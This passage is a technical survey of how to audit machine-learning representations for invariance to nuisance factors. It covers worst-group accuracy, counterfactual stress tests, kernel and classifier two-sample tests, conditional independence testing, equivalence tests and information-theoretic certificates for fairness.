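The second model relies on reputation three times as much as the first, but its ratio is closer to the perfect classifier's value of 1. The new score ranks the two models correctly.

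The new score also depends on β, though. It equals a / (a + (2β − 1)δ), so the same model, with accuracies of 95% and 75%, scores 97.7% if the linked test uses β = 0.6 and 91.4% if it uses β = 0.9. A model that guesses at random scores 100%, because its accuracy doesn't drop when the link is removed. Reporting the two accuracies behind a and δ would avoid both problems.

Identifiability hardly changed. The probe's accuracy in predicting the product stayed within two percentage points of that of always guessing the most common product. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that a representation judged invariant by identifiability does not guarantee an invariant model.

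The conclusion about the score is correct, but the experiment doesn't show that H was independent of the product. On the unlinked test in the example, the model predicts "positive" for 60% of film A's reviews and 40% of film B's, although half of each film's reviews are positive. The predictions differ between products in this way whenever the new score is below 100% by more than chance would explain. Since the model computes its predictions from H, H must depend on the product too. Either the probe didn't detect that dependence, or its accuracy didn't reflect it.

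As an earlier example showed, knowing which half of a 50-product catalogue a review comes from barely raises the accuracy of guessing the product. With β = 1, the halves are the praised and the criticised products. If the model classifies 90% of linked reviews correctly, its predictions raise the chance of guessing the product only from 2% to 3.6%. That gain is within the margin that Bouvier and colleagues reported, even though the discrimination is 0.8.

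A probe trained only to separate the two halves of the catalogue would have been far more informative. So would the probe's cross-entropy, which Bouvier and colleagues could have compared directly with their estimates for the text. They tried only one probe and one classifier, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for a larger model. They acknowledged that they had studied a particular case, but it led them to doubt adversarial methods more generally, partly because the nuisance factor can take so many values.

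### New products

The second test, generalization onto unknown, uses products that were absent from training. Bouvier and colleagues trained on 25 products, tested on the other 25 and repeated this for 50 random divisions. The label was independent of the product in both halves. The score is again a percentage of the accuracy on ordinary test data. For comparison, a probe tried to separate the reviews of old products from those of new ones:

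| | Accuracy kept, unfiltered | Accuracy kept, filtered twice | Probe, unfiltered | Probe, filtered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 99.4% | 99.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| Books | 98.3% | 97.2% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Electronics | 98.8% | 98.2% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| Music | 98.7% | 96.9% | 51.7% | 55.9% |

The model performed well on new products. Filtering reduced the accuracy it kept in every dataset, but by less than two points. The probe scores would have predicted this poorly, since the probe scored highest on Yelp, where the model lost the least accuracy. Bouvier and colleagues argued that their score, unlike identifiability, estimates accuracy in a new domain well. That is true, but their score has a large advantage because it is itself a measurement of accuracy on new products.

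The test is also fairly mild. The 25 new products are also books, so words of praise probably mean much the same in both halves. And because label and product were independent in training, the training data did not teach the model that certain products are good. A model can therefore pass this test and fail the previous one. The average could also hide a serious failure. Accuracy fell by 1.7% on average for unfiltered books, and a drop of more than 40% on just one of the 25 books could account for all of it.

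### From one shift to the worst group

Removing the link between label and nuisance factor is only one way to change it. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of distributions in which only this link varies. The overall frequency of each label and the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and nuisance factor stay fixed. In the paper's example, cows and penguins are equally likely to appear on grass and on snow in the member of the family that has no link.

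A model that performs well when the label and the nuisance factor are unrelated may perform badly on other members of the family. Suppose an input is the sum of the label and the nuisance factor, plus some noise. When the two are unrelated, the input tends to rise with the label, so a model can use it to predict the label. If the nuisance factor later tends to equal minus two times the label, the input tends to fall as the label rises, and so do the model's predictions. Puli and colleagues show that the best predictor for data where the two are unrelated can do worse, on another member of the family, than a predictor that ignores the input.

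They propose preventing this by requiring that, on data without the link, the nuisance factor S provide no further information about the label Y once the representation H is known (Y ⊥ S | H). The best predictor of Y from such a representation, fitted on the unlinked data, does at least as well as a predictor that ignores the input, however the link changes. The coin example, in which Y is 1 when exactly one of H and S is 1, fails this condition because S determines Y once H is known, even though H and S are independent.

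Testing can also cover the whole family by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and nuisance factor. Accuracy on any test set in the family is a weighted average of these accuracies, and changing the link changes only the weights, so accuracy can't fall below that of the worst combination. In the film example, the model classifies 85% of reviews correctly without the link, 79% if the link is reversed at the same strength, and at least 75% on any test set in the family.

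This minimum is worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of robustness on the Waterbirds images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for ordinary training. When 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background, average accuracy is 90.7% but worst-group accuracy is 64.9%. When all of them do, average accuracy falls to 74.8% and worst-group accuracy to 46.4%.

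Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, collect results for methods designed to close this gap:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Just train twice, which gives more weight to the first model's errors | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer | 92.1% | 96.7% |

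Deep feature reweighting has the best results of the three. It freezes the encoder and fits a new last layer to data balanced across the groups, so neither H nor the score of any probe trained on it changes. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve a great deal without the representation becoming any more invariant. Conversely, in the Waterbirds study described earlier, lower probe scores did not lead to higher worst-group accuracy.

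### When nobody has labelled the groups

Worst-group accuracy requires the auditor to know S for every test example and to have chosen the right S. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, marks eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or a race. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for patterns that toxicity classifiers rely on, then altered the text to check that these patterns affected the predictions. It found ten, and two kinds of language model relied on all of them in every training run. Three, including one involving interjections, don't correspond to any of the marked identities, so worst-group accuracy over those identities isn't designed to detect them.

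If nobody has recorded S, the model's errors may reveal it. Garg and colleagues consider a model that classifies birds mostly by their background. Suppose 95% of birds are on their usual background and the model's answer matches the background 98% of the time. Birds on the unusual background then make up 5% of the data but about 72% of the errors. Their method repeatedly separates the examples a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and it placed 82% of the landbirds photographed over water in the "hard" branches. If a model relies on the background only a little, most of its errors have other causes, and birds on the unusual background are harder to find.

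### The noise in a minimum

The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of eight groups, and an auditor tests it on 200 examples from each. The standard error of each accuracy is 2.8 points, and the lowest of the eight will be about 76% on average. With 50 groups, it will be about 74%. The auditor could easily mistake the low score for evidence that the model treats some group badly.

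Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied how much this matters for reported improvements. They varied a language model's instructions instead of training a representation, but used the same kind of score. On CivilComments, the best of 36 instructions raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the instructions had been better than the original, the best one would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

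The worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one instruction raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend also reporting the change for the group that initially scored lowest.

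The number of groups also affects how many gains are significant. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the researchers reassigned the same examples to ten random groups. Significant gains fell from 17 to none, although the model's answers were the same.

Unlike the Waterbirds papers, Marchenko and Somov average the accuracies for the two labels within each group before taking the minimum. They found that on CivilComments, the minimum over single combinations of group and label mostly reflected how readily the model answered "toxic". Averaging fixes this but loses the guarantee about changing links, because a model with 95% accuracy on one label and 55% on the other gets the same score as a model with 75% on both.

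Even a gain that passes these checks may not generalise to other models. Four instructions produced significant gains for the initially worst group on Gemma 3 12B, the model used to find them. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and some became significant losses.

### Whether the test set contains the right shift

Benchmarks with unseen domains resemble Bouvier's second test. For example, a model might be trained on X-rays from several hospitals and tested on X-rays from another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for this problem on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the best of them. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose between versions of a model, which is difficult without data from the new domain.

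Enforcing invariance may not help, or the test sets may not penalise models that lack it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new domain. If the new domain reversed a link that models had learned to exploit, the models that exploited it most should do worse there. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose reliance on such links. They suggest looking for events that change the links naturally, such as a pandemic.

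Average accuracy can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched for test examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, accuracy on familiar and new data had a correlation of 0.86 across models. On a subset of 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 new images, the correlation was −0.60. On CivilComments, such a subset made up about half of the test set.

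An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. But it is often unclear what the selected examples have in common, so the method can show that something in the new data penalises the better models without identifying the nuisance factor responsible.

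Question answering offers a more direct check, because researchers have already documented several shortcuts that models take. One is to pick an answer that appears close to words from the question. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, measured each model's reliance on a shortcut by the drop in accuracy between questions that it can solve and questions that it can't. They then ranked the models by this measure and by accuracy on various test sets. All the models had trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely:

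| Test set | Correlation with the ranking by shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (no shift) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five shifted test sets were much worse than ordinary test data at revealing a model's reliance on shortcuts. One reason may be that these sets share shortcuts with the ordinary data, so a model that exploits them can do well on both. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD itself, yet TriviaQA was the best test set for revealing them. The study compared fairly few models, so the differences among the top four rows may not mean much.

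### Counterfactual tests

An auditor can also edit existing data instead of finding new data. Veitch and colleagues describe this as stress testing. The auditor changes a part of the input that shouldn't matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether the prediction changes. This approximates a test of counterfactual invariance, their requirement that the prediction would have been the same if S had been different.

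A counterfactual test needs no labels, and it can detect effects that cancel out in group averages, as they do for the classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

Changing S and nothing else is difficult. Replacing "he" with "she" in a loan application is easy, but it leaves in place any first name or school name that also suggests the applicant's gender. Product reviews are harder still. If a review praises the space battles in "Star Wars", replacing the title with that of a romantic comedy makes the review incoherent. A change in the prediction may then be due to the incoherence, and the prediction may stay the same only because the battles still indicate the original film. When a nuisance factor is spread throughout the text, splitting the data as Bouvier and colleagues did is more practical.

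When a language model writes whole answers, the auditor must also decide which outputs count as the same. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person mentioned. Because two answers can give the same advice in different words, they compared the answers' quality rather than their wording. They used a reward model to score quality, which is a network trained to predict which answer people would prefer.

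Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt would not affect their training. A difference between the average scores for the "male" and "female" prompts could therefore reflect only such a constant. To correct for this, Demir and colleagues take the answers to the male prompt, change the words that refer to a man so that they refer to a woman, and score them under the female prompt alongside its original answers. They then do the same in the other direction. Because each comparison is between answers scored under the same prompt, any constant added to that prompt's scores cancels out. The reward model they used needed some correction because it gave the same answer a higher score under prompts that mentioned white people or men.

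They found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model prefers, improved the answers overall but widened the quality gaps between demographic groups. Their modified training reduced those gaps while preserving overall quality. A test limited to yes-or-no answers could not have shown either result.

Demir and colleagues also labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter. A medical question may need a different answer for a man than for a woman. A model that ignored the difference would be less useful, but an auditor who counts every changed answer as a failure would score it higher.

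An encoder can also pass a counterfactual test without producing a representation that is independent of S. Suppose a lender's encoder reads only an applicant's payment history. Changing "he" to "she" elsewhere in the file does not change H, so the encoder passes the test for every applicant. But if men and women in the population have different payment histories, H still carries information about gender.

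## Statistical tests of independence

A counterfactual test doesn't establish marginal independence, so an auditor needs a separate test for it. When the nuisance factor S is binary, the representation H is independent of S exactly when H has the same distribution in both groups. The auditor can test this with one of the many existing two-sample tests.

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. The auditor computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that H depends on S. The level limits the rate of false alarms. The test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, depends on the kind of difference, its size and the amount of data.

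### Turning a probe into a test

Checking whether a probe beats random guessing is a two-sample test, as *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) points out. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure, which trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and counts its correct predictions on held-out examples. If the distributions are equal and the samples are the same size, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, so a binomial distribution gives the p-value.

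An auditor can also obtain the p-value by shuffling, which works for groups of any size:

1. Train the probe on one part of the data and record its accuracy on the held-out part.
2. Shuffle the held-out values of S among the people, which breaks any link with H, and recompute the accuracy.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 999.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 accuracies, including the real one, are at least as high as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

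Held-out data also matter for permutation tests. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) describes a classifier that memorises its training examples. If an auditor retrains it after each shuffle and scores it on the same examples, it gets 100% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so the test never rejects independence.

Suppose a probe for gender is right 52% of the time, and men and women are equally common:

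| | 200 held-out people | 20,000 held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 104 | 10,400 |
| Expected from guessing | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation when guessing | 7 | 71 |
| p-value | about 0.3 | below 0.00000001 |

With 200 people, about a third of the shuffles do at least as well as the real data. With 20,000, almost none do, so the auditor can be confident that H depends on gender.

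Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the probe's true accuracy is ½ + ε, and the auditor tests it on n people at the 5% level, the power is

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The last column below applies to encoder A from the loan example, whose best probe is right 56% of the time.

| Held-out people | Power, true accuracy 52% | Power, true accuracy 56% |
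|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An audit of encoder A on 200 people would therefore miss the dependence almost half the time, even with the best probe. Holding out more people raises n but leaves fewer for training, which may lower ε.

The choice of score also affects a test's power. Accuracy can take only a limited number of values, which *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) identifies as a source of lost power in small datasets, such as a brain-imaging dataset of 40 samples. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tests whether features' contributions to a model's predictions are independent of a protected attribute. In its comparison, a test based on AUC had more power than one based on accuracy.

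### Maximum mean discrepancy

A second kind of test needs no classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for vectors much further apart than the width σ. Let x and x′ be the representations of two random men, and y and y′ those of two random women. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

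MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E denotes an average. If the groups have the same distribution, a man is as similar on average to a random woman as to another man, and the terms cancel. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the groups' averages of any function in a restricted set, which the kernel determines. The auditor estimates the MMD from the samples and shuffles S to get a p-value.

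The choice of kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. In the earlier two-prototype example, everyone in group 0 has the weights (0.5, 0.5), while half of group 1 has (1, 0) and half has (0, 1):

| Kernel | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Linear (the product x · y) | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 0.0003 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.77 |

The linear kernel compares only the groups' averages, which are equal here. A very wide Gaussian kernel does almost the same.

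*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proves that with a universal kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Roughly, a kernel is universal if sums of its similarity functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The Gaussian kernel is universal at any width. A test based on the MMD with such a kernel will therefore detect any fixed difference between the distributions if the auditor collects enough data.

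However, no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a given sample size. In a version of an example from Gretton and colleagues, the women's vectors come from a continuous distribution, and each man's vector is picked at random from a fixed list of a million draws from that distribution. Anyone with the list could tell the men's vectors from the women's, so the total variation distance is 1. But an auditor who samples 1,000 men will see no repeated vector about 61% of the time, and such a sample looks exactly like 1,000 draws from the women's distribution.

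### Kernel width and dimension

Real representations are rarely so contrived, but an unsuitable kernel width σ can hide simpler differences. The estimated MMD is almost useless to the auditor if σ is so small that every vector in the sample resembles only itself, or so large that all vectors look alike. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a choice they call a heuristic. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) instead chooses the kernel that should give the test the most power. An auditor should make this choice using data kept apart from the final test.

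High dimensions reduce power even when the kernel width is well chosen. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) studies two normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation along a single coordinate, while the other coordinates add only noise. The best possible probe is right 69% of the time in any number of dimensions. But with the median heuristic, MMD² falls from about 0.03 in 10 dimensions to about 0.0004 in 1,000, and the test's power also fell in the paper's simulations. For another family of distributions, the median heuristic made MMD² shrink exponentially with dimension, and a wider kernel worked better.

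Gretton and colleagues reported good results in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues reply that in one of those simulations the groups' averages differed along every coordinate, so each added dimension made the groups easier to separate. The relevance of each simulation to a learned representation depends on how the representation stores S. For example, if gender affects 3 of 512 coordinates, the pessimistic result is more relevant.

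Classifier tests can do better than the MMD test because the classifier learns which coordinates matter. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's comparison at the 1% significance level, a small neural network distinguished conference papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in every trial, while the standard MMD test did so in 90.6% of trials. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the MMD test succeeded in every trial and the neural network in 99.7%.

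### Factors with many values

If S is age, there are no two groups to compare, and splitting people into age bands discards information. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids this by applying the MMD to pairs (H, S). It compares the actual distribution of the pairs with the one they would have if H and S were independent. An auditor can estimate it as follows:

1. For every two people, compute the similarity of their representations with one kernel, and the similarity of their values of S with another. This gives two square tables.
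2. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when people of similar age also tend to have similar representations. Comparing it with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the ages gives a p-value. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation H and age S are independent.

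The same method can test all 50 products at once if the auditor sets the similarity between two reviews' products to 1 when the products match and 0 otherwise. With two equally common groups, this similarity measure makes HSIC one eighth of MMD², so the two criteria agree.

HSIC can also miss some kinds of dependence, depending on its kernels. With linear kernels, it reduces to a sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of H and the values of S. *FairSplit* uses this version in its theoretical analysis, although its method applies a Gaussian kernel to the representation. The linear version is zero in the two-prototype example.

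A closely related measure, distance covariance, uses distances between people instead of similarities. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that a test based on it can miss nonlinear relationships between high-dimensional vectors. If no coordinate of one vector is correlated with any coordinate of the other, the test is no more likely to reject independence than if the vectors were independent.

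Both statistics can handle several protected attributes at once, but the auditor has to choose the null hypothesis carefully. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) describes two. The first is that the predictions are independent of the attributes taken together. Testing it would catch the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The second is that the predictions and all the attributes are mutually independent, which is stricter because it also requires the attributes to be independent of one another. If age and marital status are related, a test of this second hypothesis could reject a model that gives everyone the same prediction.

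### Why the training penalty makes a poor test

Engineers often train a model to minimise one of these statistics. *FairSplit* penalises HSIC. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* penalises distance covariance, then proposes the same family of statistics for testing the predictions. Using a statistic for both training and testing causes different problems on the training data than on new data.

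The p-value is invalid on the training data because the encoder has learned to make the statistic small for these people's real values of S, but not for shuffled values. The real statistic can therefore be lower than nearly all the shuffled ones even when H depends on S.

On new people, the false-alarm rate is correct again, so a rejection is still good evidence of dependence. But the test may have little power, because training has removed the dependence that the statistic detects most easily, and any that remains is likely to be of a kind it detects poorly. Suppose an engineer penalises the MMD with σ = 5 and the encoder learns the two-prototype representation. The penalty is then only 0.0003, so it does almost nothing to change the encoder. Louizos and colleagues trained their autoencoder with a kernel penalty, but probes could still recover some information about S.

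Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn of the same problem with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. The discriminator may overfit to quirks of the generator and test the finished images poorly, so they train a new one on held-out data. Someone auditing a representation can likewise use a new classifier, or a kernel of a different type or width.

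### When a test finds nothing

A non-significant result can occur because H and S are independent or because the test lacked the power to detect their dependence. The p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In the first table, 52% accuracy gave a p-value of about 0.3 with 200 people but was very strong evidence of dependence with 20,000.

Researchers still use non-significant results to support claims of independence. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) learns a hidden attribute that should be independent of sex and race. One of its two checks is a chi-square test, a standard test for categorical data. The p-values were all above 0.01, which the paper reports as no significant dependence. A threshold of 0.01 is lenient for this purpose, because lowering the threshold makes a non-significant result more likely.

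The paper's other check is more informative because it measures the size of the dependence. Normalised mutual information was near zero, and the paper notes that researchers commonly treat values below 0.001 as negligible. Whether they are negligible depends on the application. If both variables are binary and evenly split, a value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of nearly 4 percentage points between the groups. A gap of that size would not be significant at the 0.01 level in a sample of fewer than about 4,800 people.

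### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The auditor first sets a tolerance θ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the groups are nearly alike. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, trace the idea to drug testing, where a company must show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. The burden of proof falls on whoever claims invariance, and a small sample makes the claim harder to establish instead of easier.

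Suppose an auditor will tolerate a probe accuracy below 55%. The probe that is right 52% of the time gives these results:

| | 200 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Is accuracy above 50%? | Not established (p ≈ 0.3) | Yes |
| Is accuracy below 55%? | Not established (p ≈ 0.2) | Yes |

The large sample supports the conclusions that H depends on gender and that this probe can exploit the dependence only slightly. The small sample supports neither conclusion. A better probe might still exceed 55%.

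Liu and Gandy test the whole distribution using the MMD. One version of their test assumes that the estimated MMD² is roughly normally distributed. This assumption fails when the tolerance θ is small, so the test declares distributions equivalent too often. The other version estimates the sampling error by resampling the data, and declares equivalence only if the estimated MMD plus an allowance for that error is below θ. It has less power but controlled errors in their experiments, including one that compared images of the digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s.

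Shuffling group labels can't provide the threshold for a test with a tolerance, because it simulates groups with identical distributions. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) makes this point about a test that rejects only when the difference exceeds a tolerance, which is the opposite aim to that of an equivalence test. The paper's test avoids flagging trivial differences in huge samples, but its failure to reject isn't evidence of equivalence.

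The hardest part is choosing the tolerance, θ. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest value at which the test has a chosen probability, such as 80%, of declaring two identical distributions equivalent. This is convenient, but it makes θ larger when the sample is smaller, so an auditor with little data would apply a lenient standard. It would be better to base θ on the harm a difference could do.

It is hard to tell from a small MMD how much harm is possible. In the 1,000-dimensional example of Reddi and colleagues, the MMD is only about 0.02, but a classifier that separates the groups as well as possible has a discrimination of 0.38. An equivalence test based on the MMD therefore doesn't replace a bound that covers every downstream classifier.

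### Conditioning on the label

An auditor may instead want to test conditional independence, H ⊥ S | Y. If Y has only a few values, this is no harder in principle. The auditor can test repayers and defaulters separately and combine the results, or shuffle gender only among people with the same label. Encoder A would usually pass, because it treats men and women with the same outcome alike.

When Y is continuous, such as the share of a loan that each person repaid, hardly any two people have exactly the same Y, so there is almost nobody to shuffle. Grouping people into bands of similar Y can cause false alarms. For example, among people who repaid between 60% and 80%, the men may have repaid more on average than the women. If H tracks repayment, it will then differ by gender within the band even if conditional independence holds exactly.

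*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a conditional independence test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution in which Y is continuous, then its power is at most 5% against every distribution that violates conditional independence. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. Unconditional tests don't have this limitation, because shuffling always controls their false-alarm rate.

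A rough intuition is that a continuous Y can hide information in its distant decimal places. Whenever H and S are dependent given Y, changing those digits to encode S makes H and S conditionally independent, because the exact value of the new Y determines S. The data still look practically the same. There are endless ways to hide S like this, and a test that avoids false alarms for all of them can't reject independence on the original data either.

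A useful test must therefore assume something about the data, for example that the average of H changes smoothly with Y. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes its main assumption explicit:

1. Predict H from Y with a regression, and predict S from Y with another.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value to get the residuals.
3. Multiply each person's two residuals, and test whether the products average zero.

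When H and S are single numbers, the false-alarm rate is approximately correct in large samples if both regressions are accurate enough. Shah and Peters extend the method to vectors. The test detects only dependence that makes the residuals correlated. If the two-prototype pattern held within every value of Y, the products of the residuals would average zero and the test would miss it.

The theorem also applies to the condition that Puli and colleagues proposed for robustness, that S provide no further information about Y once H is known. Testing this condition requires conditioning on H, which is usually a continuous vector, so the difficulty arises even when the label and the nuisance factor are both binary, as with repayment and gender.

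## Upper bounds and certificates

Before a bank publishes representations of its applicants, it needs to know the most that any user could discriminate with them. For a binary S, this maximum is d, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of representations. Probes give only lower bounds on d, however many the bank trains, so it needs an upper bound.

### Bounding the mutual information

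An upper bound on the mutual information between H and S would be enough to bound d. If two groups are equally common and the mutual information is I bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that d is at most √(1.39 × I). Encoder A's mutual information is 0.0104 bits, so its d is at most 0.12, which is also its true value.

Moyer and colleagues derived an upper bound on this quantity, written I(H; S), in four steps:

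1. By a general identity, I(H; S) = I(H; X) − I(H; X | S) + I(H; S | X). The last term is zero, because the encoder computes H from X alone, so S adds nothing about H once X is known.
2. I(H; X | S) is the information that H gives about the input to someone who already knows S. It equals the entropy of X given S, minus the entropy of X given both H and S.
3. Substituting, I(H; S) = I(H; X) + entropy of X given H and S − entropy of X given S.
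4. The middle term is unknown, but a decoder that tries to reconstruct X from H and S has a cross-entropy at least that large.

The result is

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; X) + cross-entropy of the decoder − entropy of X given S.

The first term penalises the encoder for everything it stores about the input, and the second penalises it for losing what the decoder needs. Since the decoder receives S separately, storing S adds to the first penalty without reducing the second.

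Suppose an applicant's file has only two bits, gender and whether the payment record is good, which are independent and evenly split. The entropy of the file given gender is then 1 bit. With the best possible decoder, the terms are:

| What the encoder keeps | Compression term | Reconstruction term | Sum | Sum minus 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and record | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gender only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
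| Record only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the true leakage in every row. In training, Moyer and colleagues minimise the sum and ignore the final subtraction. This doesn't affect which encoder is best, because the entropy of X given S depends on the data, not the encoder.

### Why the constant matters for an audit

The constant does matter to an auditor who wants to know how much information is left. Here, a sum of 1 bit means no leakage only because the file's entropy given gender is exactly 1 bit. Nobody knows this entropy for a real loan file. A lower value of the training objective therefore shows that one encoder has a smaller upper bound on leakage than another on the same data, but not that either encoder's representation is close to independent of gender. In the retest described earlier, a probe still predicted gender from the representation that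 Moyer and colleagues had trained this way, with accuracy well above the majority rate.

An auditor who estimates the constant must subtract a number no larger than the true entropy to keep the inequality valid. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that for any method that gives a high-confidence lower bound on entropy for every possible distribution, the value it produces from N samples will almost never exceed about 2 ln N + 5. With a million people, that limit is 33 nats, or 47 bits.

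Repeats are rare in small samples for the same reason that shared birthdays are rare in small groups. A sample of 1,000 files with no repeats could easily come from a population of ten million equally common files, whose entropy is about 23 bits, or from a vastly larger population. The sample would look the same, so a bound that is safe in both cases has to stay low.

Suppose the loan files really have 300 bits of entropy given gender. The compression and reconstruction terms must add to at least 300 bits, because mutual information can't be negative. Subtracting at most 47 bits from that sum leaves an upper bound of at least 253 bits on a quantity that can't exceed 1 bit.

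McAllester and Stratos show that the same limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information. This matters less here because the information about gender is at most 1 bit and the information about 50 products is at most 5.6 bits, both well within the limit. They also suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies. This worked better in their experiments than the usual lower bounds, but the estimate can be too high or too low, so it can't guarantee a bound.

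### Checking more criteria

Finding zero discrimination across many classifiers and thresholds is not enough, in general, to show that a representation is invariant. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for any finite list of such criteria, treating each criterion as a function whose average should be the same in both groups. If the groups' distributions differ but every criterion on the list is satisfied, some other criterion is violated. Under some assumptions about the data, the worst remaining violation shrinks as the list grows but doesn't reach zero.

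The theorem does not apply when H can take only a few values. If H has three possible values and the groups have equal shares at two of them, they must also have equal shares at the third, so no classifier can tell the groups apart from H. A finite list of checks is therefore enough in this case, and the first practical certificates relied on that.

### Certifying a finite set of cells

Jovanović and colleagues call their method FARE, for "fairness with restricted encoders". The encoder is a decision tree with k leaves, or cells. All inputs in the same cell get the same representation, built from the typical feature values of the training examples in that cell. The tree's splits balance making each cell uniform in the label Y with keeping it evenly mixed in S.

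With so few possible representations, the best probe is easy to describe. In each cell it guesses the group that is more likely to produce that cell. Suppose men and women are equally common and the encoder has three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men who land in the cell | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of women who land in the cell | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of all applicants in the cell | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
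| Larger group's share of the cell | 55.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
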